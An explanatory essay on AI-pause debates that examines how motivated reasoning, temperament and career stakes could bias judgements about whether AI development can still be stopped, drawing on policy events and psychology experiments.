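# Motivated reasoning and temperament in judgements about whether AI can still be stopped

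## What observers say about stopping AI, and what could bias them

Motivated reasoning is reasoning skewed, usually without the person noticing, towards a conclusion they want for reasons other than the evidence. Psychologists have studied it mostly in politics, health and people's opinions of themselves. It has become a common accusation in arguments about artificial intelligence, often over whether anyone could still stop the technology. Some people who follow AI closely say it is too late, while others who read the same news are drafting bills and treaties.

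Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. A pause is any deliberate, enforced halt or limit on developing more capable AI, whether temporary, open-ended or permanent. An observer's verdict is their stated judgement on whether AI development can still be stopped or paused. The inevitability claim is the verdict that somebody will build AGI or superintelligence no matter what anyone now chooses.

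Stakes and temperament could both bias an observer's judgement about whether AI can still be stopped. A stake is anything the observer would gain or lose if people accepted the judgement, such as pay, shares, status or friendships. Temperament is a person's lasting tendency towards hope, fear, gloom or calm, whatever the subject. A new job can change someone's stakes, but it usually doesn't change their temperament.

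### Pause proposals in late 2026

The best-known demand for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

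Since then the idea has reached legislatures. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the United Kingdom. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The government refused. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Perrigo (2026) described a United States bill with the same aim in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

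Later that month, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. In the same week, the UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing" and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that the week's groundswell "should dispel any misperceptions that AI-driven dystopia and death are inevitable". In *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state with a narrower demand for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

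Support also comes from inside the companies. Drake Thomas of the AI company Anthropic signed an open letter on pacing AI development and said its existence gave him "a lot of hope for humanity's survival", in a comment reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026). Some advocates think very little time remains. Jurkovic (2026) argues in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that if the leading company fails to solve the safety problem in time, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months.

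None of these demands, declarations and bills is an enforced halt. Anyone who judges whether AI can still be stopped is therefore making a political forecast, with few close precedents to check it against.

### Danger, desirability and feasibility

In public arguments about AI, people tend to merge three questions: how dangerous AI is, whether a pause would be good, and whether anyone could bring one about. Answering one does not settle the others.

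In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. That estimate alone doesn't show what he thinks about pauses, which he addressed a month later in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). There he argues that a single company could stop its own capability research on its own terms, move the staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. People's estimates of the danger don't determine their views of this plan, which someone could think sensible at a 5% risk or useless at 50%.

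Even a high danger from AI doesn't quite settle whether a pause is desirable. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, explains why while summarising an analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a simplified version of the calculation, let *R* be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if somebody builds it now. Let *b* be a person's chance of dying from something else during a year of waiting, and let *r* be the amount by which a year of safety research lowers *R*. Suppose that somebody eventually builds superintelligence, and that a safe one would remove the other risks. Building now gives a survival chance of 1 − *R*, and waiting a year gives (1 − *b*)(1 − *R* + *r*). Waiting is better when *r* is larger than roughly *b*(1 − *R*).

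Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on *r*. If a year of research achieves nothing, waiting is the worse choice even when *R* is 99%. Carlsmith sets *b* at 0.75% for individuals, from about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, and at 0.1% for the survival of civilisation. To justify waiting, safety research then has to lower the risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks it would easily do that for some years, though maybe not for decades. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive and concludes that delays of more than a few years are generally not worth it. So two people can agree that the danger is grave and still disagree about a long pause without either being biased.

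### The inevitability claim at full length

The claim that AI is inevitable depends on whether stopping it is feasible. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all human work, make the fullest case for inevitability in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They write about machines that replace workers entirely rather than about superintelligence, but their reasoning would apply to both.

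They begin by arguing that people discover the tree of possible technologies rather than design it, because physical constraints make inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope, for example, before learning to grind lenses. As evidence, they cite inventors who arrived at the same thing independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, an ocean apart. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also argue that societies without contact converge. The Aztecs whom Cortés met in 1519 had irrigation, street grids, currency, a tax bureaucracy and a standing army, after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

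Once a step becomes possible and profitable, economic incentives lead somebody to take it. A country that declines advanced AI would soon fall far behind the others, and a machine that needs no human helper will outcompete a tool that does. In their example, a cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

Barnett and colleagues address two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. The United States nearly gave up building nuclear power stations, but it lost little by doing so because coal, oil and gas did the same job for about the same money. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test because these have no substitute, and many countries built them. They concede that human cloning appears to be an exception, but answer that it has been feasible for only about one generation and would take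 decades or centuries to confer any competitive advantage. From these cases, and from failed attempts to control the printing press, British industrial machinery and encryption software, they conclude that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They argue that AI offers such advantages, so the only choice left is to hasten it or wait while others build it. They add that full automation would be a good thing, and the essay ends with a notice that the company is hiring.

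Some steps in the argument are weaker than others. Simultaneous discovery shows what happens when inventors are free to pursue an idea, but it is little evidence of what happens when governments jointly forbid one. The argument depends mostly on the rule about overwhelming advantage, which rests on a handful of cases chosen for the essay. Even the nuclear case is mixed evidence. Most states have never built the bomb, and many of them are bound by treaty not to. But if one reckless builder of superintelligence is enough to endanger everyone, it is not very reassuring that most states abstained from building the bomb.

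*The history, epistemology and strategy*, an essay on technological restraint, disputes the historical premise. It reports a "surprisingly diverse" record of delay and restraint, including for strategically promising technologies that people at the time thought nearly inevitable. It adds that historians probably undercount decisions to hold back, because technologies that nobody deployed are hard to study. The essay claims only that this should make people slightly more optimistic about restraint, not that restraining AGI would be easy or wise.

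In their Mechanize essay, Barnett and colleagues also concede that delay may be possible, though they rule out forgoing the technology for good. Their essay therefore doesn't prove that a temporary pause is impossible.

### Four combinations of wish and verdict

Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. The group proposes delaying it to 2040. Mechanize gives nearly the same forecast but wants to speed up AI development.

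Other people who want a pause think that governments can prevent superintelligence, at least for now. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urged them in September not to wait for another "warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). In a June essay for the online magazine Persuasion, he had argued that building frontier AI is an industrial process, large enough for outsiders to monitor it and, if need be, intervene. But algorithms are improving and chips are getting smaller and more efficient, so within a few years the necessary resources could shrink until monitoring becomes impossible. He therefore wanted the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home now and negotiate an international ban. A reader who commented on the essay cited the same trend in computing power and concluded that nobody outside a building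 can detect what the scientists inside are doing.

In *Stop!* (2026), Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, pleads with AI researchers, rather than governments, to stop working on recursive self-improvement. He answers objections by arguing that specialised models can still deliver medical benefits and that today's systems have hardly begun to spread through the economy. On China, he calls for a verifiable agreement and argues that Beijing has at least as much reason to want one. He assumes that such an agreement is achievable and spends little time arguing for it.

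The LessWrong author wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause for nearly the opposite of Mechanize's reason. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and a surge of investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of markets. It argues that a pause would break the momentum and drive capital away, and would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long slump from which the field might struggle to restart. Since wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction, the worry is that a pause would stop AI development for too long. Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace (2026) had written in *Live disagreements with people around me* that there was a low risk of not restarting for an extremely long time. She compared the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear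 of never getting warm again.

| | Thinks stopping AI achievable | Thinks stopping AI impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a pause | Miotti, September 2026; Ralston, November 2026 | AI Futures Project, July 2026, as Axios reported (stopping for good is impossible, delay is not) |
| Does not want a pause | wolajacy, November 2026 | Barnett and colleagues, October 2025 (stopping for good is impossible, delay may not be) |

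The example in the top right cell fits least well, because a group that proposes a delay to 2040 clearly thinks some pause is feasible. A better example is another reader of Miotti's essay on Persuasion, who called an AI arms control treaty "much needed" but expected one only if the superintelligent AIs themselves decided to allow it. Signed manifestos for this position are rare, presumably because people who think a cause is hopeless have little reason to campaign for it.

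Still, this view was once common. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes people who feared AI and yet treated coordinating to stop it as delusional. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 most people working on AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely, and that they raised their estimate after ChatGPT alerted the public to AI. This is one participant's memory, but if he is right, a whole group changed its mind about whether a pause was achievable while still wanting the same outcome.

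The observers in the top right and bottom left of the table show that people don't always believe what they hope. Fear of AI doesn't always produce despair about stopping it either, since Miotti and Ralston have the fear without the despair. But a handful of chosen examples cannot show how common each combination is. Wish and verdict could be closely correlated across a large sample of observers, even with somebody in every cell.

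### Verdicts that change the odds

Carlsmith doesn't fit neatly into any of the cells. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI development for at least several years, and he wants ours to build the ability to do so in case it needs it. He is guarded about using that ability. He is "comparatively optimistic" about domestic regulation, though fairly pessimistic in absolute terms, and he thinks international restraint would be much harder. Inspectors can track chips, which come from a very specific supply chain, but they cannot easily monitor research on algorithms, and better algorithms increase what can be done with every chip that escapes control. He also worries that a badly designed regime could concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. He still considers more thorough success "a live possibility". He discloses that he works at Anthropic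 and is writing only for himself.

His essay also explains how a judgement about whether AI can be stopped can affect the outcome. Carlsmith doubts the common description of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. In his example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first and 60% if the rival does, so you have a strong reason to race when the rival is racing. But if both hold back, the chance falls to 10%. Racing alone would then add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which winning may well not be worth. If it isn't, each side's best move is to do what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and its outcome depends on what the players expect of each other. If both governments hear that the other is certain to race, both will race, and the prediction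 will come true.

The numbers are illustrative, and Carlsmith points out that a player who does not believe in the danger will race regardless. But the game's structure still gives a practical reason to care about bias, because a biased judgement in either direction can help bring about the future it predicts. People who are too pessimistic may miss an agreement that was available, and those who are too hopeful may waste effort on one that fails.

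Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of ideas. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. Their paper is mainly about whether AGI will transform society at all. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect that it will, and "skeptics", and argue that the two sides disagree on three questions that no experiment can settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what course technological growth takes over the long run. On the last question, they imagine growth exploding if innovations multiply faster than bottlenecks, stagnating if bottlenecks multiply faster, and staying roughly steady if the two keep pace. What people expect of AI then depends heavily on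 which of these views of history they already hold.

Applying this to the question of stopping AI is an inference, though an easy one in Mechanize's case. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which is a view of how history works more than a finding about computers. Fisher and Severini's study relies on a close reading of published arguments. That method can show that a conclusion depends on untested assumptions, but it can't show why a given person holds them, and people may arrive at a philosophy of history without motivated reasoning.

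Some participants in the debate attribute views about AI to temperament or self-interest. Fisher and Severini cite Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google over his fears about AI. He attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to disposition and mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed". They also cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismissed some of those who warn about AI as "self-interested opportunists".

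Such explanations are too easy to fit to whatever an observer says. Someone who dreads a pause has a reason to call it hopeless, so that nobody tries, and also a reason to call it likely, so that its opponents act. Someone who badly wants one might overstate its chances to recruit allies, or understate them to guard against disappointment.

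## How motives change the weighing of evidence

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard description of motivated reasoning. She proposed that motives act through ordinary thinking, by changing which beliefs people call to mind, how they form new ones and how they judge evidence. People who want to be accurate use the methods they think most appropriate, while people who want a particular conclusion use the methods most likely to produce it. But Kunda held that people can reach a favoured conclusion only if they can construct a seemingly reasonable case for it.

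Epley and Gilovich (2016) argue in *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* that people reason their way to the conclusions they like rather than simply choosing to believe them. Someone who longs for a pause in AI development, for example, has to find support such as a precedent or an opinion poll before concluding that governments will agree to one. The resulting argument may be respectable, which is one reason motivated reasoning is hard to spot from outside. This also suggests that motives have most influence where there are respectable arguments on both sides, as there are on whether anyone can stop AI.

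Confirmation bias, a wider term than motivated reasoning, means favouring evidence for what one already believes, whether or not a wish is the cause. Since people often want their existing beliefs to be true, many experiments measure the combined effects of wishes and prior beliefs.

### Choosing a frame

People have to decide what a question consists of before they weigh any evidence. One observer may use a conjunctive frame, listing the steps that must all succeed for a treaty to stop AI: the US government wants it, China agrees, inspectors can find the chips, companies comply, and later governments keep the deal. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the treaty's chance of success is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

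Another observer may frame the question disjunctively, listing several things that could each stop AI on their own: national laws, limits on chip supplies, a withdrawal of investment, court rulings, or a voluntary halt by the companies. If each has only a 20% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

These figures are invented, but they show how two people can reach opposite verdicts without misjudging any single item. The conjunctive list leaves out every route except a treaty. The disjunctive list may include brakes that would only delay AI, and its result depends heavily on the brakes being independent. If all five depend on the same wave of public alarm, they will work or fail together, and the chance that any of them works drops back towards 20%.

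Both frames appear in the arguments about AI. Barnett and colleagues think somebody will always take a profitable step, so stopping AI would require everyone to abstain. Carlsmith observes that advanced chips come from a very specific supply chain, which suggests instead that AI might be slowed or stopped at a single point.

Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive biases before turning to AI alignment in 2022, noticed the same split in estimates of AI risk. In a 2026 LessWrong essay, he compared two models from 2022. Carlsmith had listed six steps that must all happen before AI causes a disaster and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares, who thinks disaster is the default, had listed the conditions that must all hold for humanity to avoid it, and put the risk above 90%. Herd could make both frames match his own estimate only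 by deliberately aiming for it.

He doesn't think either man is trapped in his frame, and he found no experiment close enough to this kind of thinking to show how much framing matters. It is also unclear whether people's motives determine which frame they adopt. A wish might make one list feel more natural than another, but an observer could also pick up a frame from the first good essay they read and adopt its verdict too.

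### Selecting evidence

Psychologists have measured the next stage, the choice of what to read, much more often. They typically give participants a list of titles, some that agree with the participants' views and some that don't, and record which ones they open. Hart and colleagues pooled such studies in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (2009) and found an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of agreeable material, equivalent to choosing the agreeable article about 66% of the time when offered one of each. People who follow AI for a living have probably already met the main arguments on both sides. Herd suspects that they are selective instead about which arguments they take seriously and think about at length.

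A wish can also affect what evidence people think to look for. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) used a well-known puzzle. Participants see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards they would turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Only about 20% of people solve the puzzle, and many choose the 4, which cannot break the rule, and overlook the 7.

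In the first of two experiments, 44 Cornell undergraduates filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", the strength and volatility of their emotions. They then tested a claim about a group of monks and rabbis. Some students read that every man with high lability had died early, and others read the same about low lability. Each card stood for one man, with his lability on one side and an early or late death on the other. Of the 24 students whose own type was linked to early death, 11 chose the right pair of cards to turn over, compared with 2 of the other 20.

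Dawson and colleagues explain the gap by the standard of proof people apply. People in effect ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim, and can find some support for almost anything, but they ask "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one and look for the flaw. In this puzzle, the fear made people reason better. Paying participants for correct answers had achieved little in earlier studies, so a general wish to be right apparently doesn't have the same effect. The sample was small, but the second experiment, which used a threatening stereotype instead of early death, had a similar result.

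The inevitability claim has the same form as the rule in the puzzle: if a technology offers an overwhelming advantage, somebody builds it. Only a technology that offered such an advantage and that nobody built could refute it, so to test the claim, one has to look at technologies people held back from building. If the result with the cards carries over to AI, which is an inference, people who dislike the claim will look for such cases sooner than people who like it. Supporters of a pause have a similar rule, that governments cooperate once they are frightened enough. To test it, they would need to look at cases where cooperation failed and ask how frightened the governments were.

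### Evaluating evidence

Once people have a piece of evidence, they must decide how much it should change their beliefs. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

In September 2026, 22 countries declared that humans must keep control of AI. One observer may think governments are three times as likely to sign such a text if a binding treaty is on its way as if it isn't. Another may think they are equally likely to sign either way, which makes the ratio 1. If both observers started at even odds, the first now gives the treaty a 75% chance and the second still gives it 50%. Nobody can look up the correct ratio, so an observer's wishes could easily influence their estimate of it.

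In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Taber and Lodge asked participants to rate political arguments, told them to set their feelings aside and be objective, and timed them. Afterwards the participants wrote down what they had been thinking. By Herd's account, the people with the strongest views and the most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to criticise them. They seldom tried to improve an opposing argument or find fault with one they agreed with. When these participants had more time to respond, the bias in their ratings reached 30–40%.

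Ditto and colleagues (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled experiments on partisan bias and found an average correlation of 0.245 between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it. Herd translates an effect of this size into a difference of roughly 8–16% in ratings, such as 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. The correlation was similar for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). Supporters and opponents of an AI pause are different groups from these, but the finding gives neither side much reason to assume that only the other is biased.

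### Remembering evidence

The evidence is weakest for memory. In some of the studies Herd found, people remembered agreeable arguments about 10% better. Others found no difference, and in some people remembered disagreeable arguments better. The clearest results concern people's opinions of themselves. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, cite economists who found that people better remember a good IQ test result, a successful investment or their own generosity. When Little and Nunnari tested memory for political information themselves, they found no such effect in one experiment and a small, statistically insignificant one in another.

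These tests ask people to recall particular items, so they don't show which arguments come to mind unprompted when someone thinks about AI. Herd thinks people might sometimes recall the most irritating opposing arguments instead of the best ones. Someone who rehearses only the silliest case for a pause, or the most callous case against one, will easily win the debates they imagine. But if the best opposing arguments are also the most upsetting, people might remember those, which would counteract the bias.

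### Wishes and prior beliefs can look the same

Much of this evidence can be explained without motivated reasoning. People who start with different beliefs should respond differently to the same information, even if all they want is the truth. Someone with good grounds for thinking that arms treaties usually fail is right to be suspicious of an article announcing that one is close, and to spend longer checking it for mistakes.

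Andrew Little, a political scientist at Berkeley, turned this objection into a formal proof, which he published in a journal in 2025. An earlier version was titled *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*. His model describes people who care about accuracy but also want to reach certain conclusions. He proves that each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", an imaginary person who wants only accuracy, starts from different prior beliefs, and holds the same beliefs after any piece of news.

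Suppose, as a simplified example, that Anna's evidence supports even odds of a pause, but she badly wants one, and her wish doubles whatever odds the evidence supports. Ben has no preference, and his evidence supports odds of 2 to 1. Both say the probability is 67%. If encouraging news arrives with a likelihood ratio of 3, both move to 6 to 1, or 86%. If the news is instead discouraging, with a ratio of ¼, both drop to 33%. Someone who sees only their reactions, and not the evidence they started from, cannot tell which of them is biased.

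The proof also implies that finding an unbiased explanation for somebody's reactions doesn't show that they are unbiased, because a biased explanation would fit equally well. Druckman and McGrath reached a similar view of research on climate opinion in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019). They argue that the evidence fits people who reject unwelcome facts no better than it fits people who are trying to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible.

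Bias is hard to diagnose from published opinions about AI. Miotti and a reader of his Persuasion essay drew different conclusions from the same trend in computing power. They might have different wishes, or they might have started with different beliefs about what inspectors can do, and their comments alone don't show which explanation is right.

Little and Nunnari point out that a motive that shifts only people's starting beliefs does less harm in the long run, since enough further evidence will lead them to agree. Observers of AI may not get that much evidence. If somebody builds superintelligence, whether anyone could have prevented it will no longer matter in practice, even if observers still disagree.

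### Experiments that separate the two

One way to separate motive from prior knowledge is to give people a new loyalty at random, so that those with different loyalties have the same prior knowledge on average. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did this in two experiments with 1,411 American adults, reported in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a phony personality test that appeared to assign them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true, such as that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. The researchers measured separately how well people could tell true statements from false ones and how readily they accepted statements, whether true or false. People accepted statements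 more readily when they flattered their team.

Herd describes the effect as small, but the loyalty had formed only minutes earlier and nobody had any reason to care about it. The result shows that a wish can bias judgement even when people have the same knowledge. It is not known how much larger the effect would be for someone who has spent ten years campaigning for a pause, or building the AI that campaigners want to stop.

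Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, studied how real political loyalties affect people's judgements of research. In four studies with 4,010 participants, some people rated the quality of a piece of research before they knew whether its results suited their politics, and others rated it afterwards. The first group's blind ratings served as an impartial benchmark. Celniker and Ditto also measured participants' prior beliefs and preferences separately, and found that each biased the ratings independently of the other.

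Other experiments give people information to which the correct response is known. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) measured every quantity needed to calculate how far people should change their minds about political facts, and described his participants as "cautious Bayesians". Thaler (2024), whose design Little and Nunnari call particularly sharp, asked people for an estimate that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. He then sent them a message, which might be false, saying that the truth was higher or lower than their estimate. Because people thought both directions equally likely, the direction of the message gave them no evidence about whether it was true. They still tended to trust messages that supported what they wanted to believe.

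Little and Nunnari's method relies on the order of information. For an unbiased reasoner, the logarithm of the final odds is the logarithm of the prior odds plus a term for each piece of evidence, so the order doesn't affect the result. But people can filter information to suit a wish only if they already know which conclusion they want. If knowing this before they see the evidence, rather than after, changes their final judgement, they have probably been filtering.

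The first of their experiments tested party loyalty. They showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real ballot propositions, each with supporters and opponents in both parties, so they could truthfully present any proposition as either a Democratic or a Republican cause. Participants also read a reason for or against each proposition, either before or after they saw the endorsements. The usual signs of partisan bias appeared. An endorsement from their own party moved people more than twice as much as a favourable reason, and people rated reasons that matched their prior opinions about 10 points higher out of 100. Yet the endorsement had no greater effect when people saw it before the reason, as one would expect if they were treating their party's support as honest evidence of a good policy.

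In the other experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the background information, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely than those arguing against to say they would vote for it. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. Those who knew their side first seem to have read the same information looking for points they could use.

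Two survey experiments by the communication researcher Jin Woo Kim fit this pattern. Calm partisans accepted both welcome and unwelcome evidence. Those whom Kim had randomly induced to feel adversarial dismissed more of the unwelcome evidence and disagreed more after considering the same information.

Having a side may therefore matter less than having to argue for it. Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists are more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they spend so much time arguing. If so, the same should apply to the people whose judgements about AI get the most attention, including campaigners, company founders and regular contributors to online debates. But this is an inference from people who argued an assigned side for a few minutes. Real advocates usually choose their side, some because the evidence persuaded them.

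Intelligence doesn't protect people much from motivated reasoning, though fears that it makes the bias worse seem exaggerated. Influential research suggested that clever people use their skills mainly to defend what they already think. According to Herd, those findings have not replicated, but expertise doesn't usually reduce the bias either. *Bayesian or biased?* is a little more encouraging. It compared people's political beliefs with an unbiased benchmark, and the more analytic thinkers came closer to it.

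### Why the question of stopping AI leaves room for bias

Experts often judge well by intuition, without going through the evidence step by step. Daniel Kahneman, who studied intuition's mistakes, and Gary Klein, who studied its successes, wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) to work out when to trust it. As Herd summarises their answer, the subject must have stable regularities, the expert must have had enough practice at recognising them, and feedback must be quick and clear. Chess, firefighting and parts of medicine meet these conditions, but stock-picking and long-range geopolitical forecasting don't.

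Herd adds broad questions about the future of AI to the second group, and whether anyone can stop AI seems clearly to belong there. There are few precedents, people disagree about which ones count, and nobody has experience of dealing with a superintelligence. Feedback on the main question may come only once, and too late to improve anyone's judgement. An observer can therefore stay too hopeful or too gloomy about a pause for years, whereas a firefighter who let hope affect his reading of a burning building would soon discover his error.

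Some forecasters beat experts on political questions by breaking problems into parts, updating often and keeping score. Herd doubts that their skill transfers to AI, because they developed it on shorter-term questions with plenty of feedback. Some parts of the AI question are similar, such as whether Sobel's bill gets through Parliament or whether two governments agree on inspections by a certain date. Observers will get a definite answer to these fairly soon and can learn from being wrong. Herd worries that justified confidence about such narrow questions spreads to the larger question of whether AI can still be stopped.

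A lack of feedback lets errors of all kinds go uncorrected, including those that come from wishful thinking, but it does not by itself push anyone in a particular direction. Wishes can also distort judgement when there is a clear right answer. Little and Nunnari cite an experiment by Exley and Kessler in which people made basic mistakes in addition when the wrong total was more pleasant to believe.

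### How small biases might add up

No study has measured how much bias accumulates while somebody thinks about a hard question for months or years. Herd tried to estimate it by giving each stage a factor that multiplies the odds of the favoured conclusion. A factor of 1 means no bias. He counted every stage twice, once for a person's own thinking and once for the influence of the people they trust, who have biases too. The table lists the personal factor first, or a single figure where the two factors are the same.

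| Kind of reasoner | Frame | Selection | Evaluation | Memory | Product of all eight, *B* | Adjusted *B* | An even 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful reasoner | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful about selecting evidence | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 2.87 | 2.31 | 70% |
| Typical thinker | 1.25 | 1.9 and 2 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 9.01 | 6.61 | 87% |
| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 and 4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 63.5 | 44.8 | 98% |

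For the typical thinker, the four personal factors multiply to 2.93 and the four social ones to 3.08, which gives a *B* of 9.01. Herd then allows for the fact that the biases won't all push the same way. His adjusted figure is 1 + 0.7(*B* − 1), or 6.61 in this case. If an unbiased look at the evidence would give even odds, the biased odds are 6.61 to 1. Dividing the adjusted *B* by itself plus 1 turns them into a probability of 87%. For the very careful reasoner, the same steps lead from 1.56 to 1.39 and then to 58%. (Herd's own table has slightly lower figures in places because he cuts off decimals.)

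By this arithmetic, if two typical thinkers with opposite wishes both had evidence that supported giving an AI pause a 50% chance, one would say 87% and the other 13%.

But Herd calls the inputs little better than order-of-magnitude estimates, even though they are given as decimals. The framing factors are guesses, and most of the social ones are copied from the personal ones. Even the figures based on experiments don't measure changes in the odds of a belief. Hart and colleagues' 1.92 describes which articles people choose, but Herd uses 1.9 as the factor by which those choices shift the odds. The real shift depends on how many articles people read and how convincing those are. If someone reads four friendly articles and two hostile ones, and each shifts the odds by a factor of 1.2 in its own direction, the overall shift is 1.2², or 1.44. If each article shifts the odds by a factor of 2,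 the overall shift is 4. Similarly, a 12% higher rating for an argument need not mean a 12% larger change in the odds.

Multiplying the stages assumes that they are separate, but they may overlap. Taber and Lodge's participants judged arguments partly by remembering objections, so a measure of biased evaluation already includes some biased memory. Herd is unsure whether memory and selection should count separately. Counting only the three personal stages for which he had experimental figures lowers *B* to 2.34, and the typical thinker ends up at 66% instead of 87%.

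The adjustment is also an assumption. Herd describes 0.7 as a correlation between the biases, but his formula just removes 30% of the excess over 1, and he doesn't derive it from any model of correlated errors. Shrinking the logarithm of *B* would be at least as natural, since evidence adds up on that scale. This would take the typical thinker to 82% and the one in the echo chamber to 95%.

Finally, the table covers confirmation bias from every source, and the share that comes from wishes is unknown. Herd defends only the general claim that biases compound in complex reasoning, and the arithmetic supports him to the extent that the stages are distinct and their biases mostly run in the same direction. But a large gap between two estimates doesn't prove bias. If one observer puts the chance of a pause at 87% and another puts it at 13%, bias could have produced the whole gap, but so could different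 starting beliefs, even if both observers are honest.

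## Careers, money and loyalty

An employee of an AI company who says that nobody can stop AI may have good evidence, or may be making a sales pitch, as critics often suspect. The employee may also sincerely believe something they would have doubted in another job. Experiments suggest that people easily come to believe what suits their interests, even when they would earn more by being accurate.

### Roles, pay and sincere belief

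Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, randomly assigned 98 business students to act as plaintiff or defendant in a $100,000 claim over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a judge had awarded on the same evidence, and earned a reward for a close guess. Among the 26 pairs who received no other instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', a gap of about 70% of the judge's actual award of $30,560.

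This bias worked against the students' own interests. Every five minutes without a settlement cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees, which lowered their course grades, yet 35% of these pairs still had no deal after half an hour. In the other 23 pairs, the students first wrote down the weaknesses of their own case. Their average gap was only $4,676, and 4% of the pairs failed to settle. In an earlier experiment, students who had only been told about the bias expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune. That is hard to explain if the students were exaggerating on purpose.

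Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also describe a field study that found self-serving ideas of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so the bias isn't confined to students playing assigned roles. Stark and Milyavsky, who ran a similar exercise with 468 American law students, say that both lawyers and law students are prone to it.

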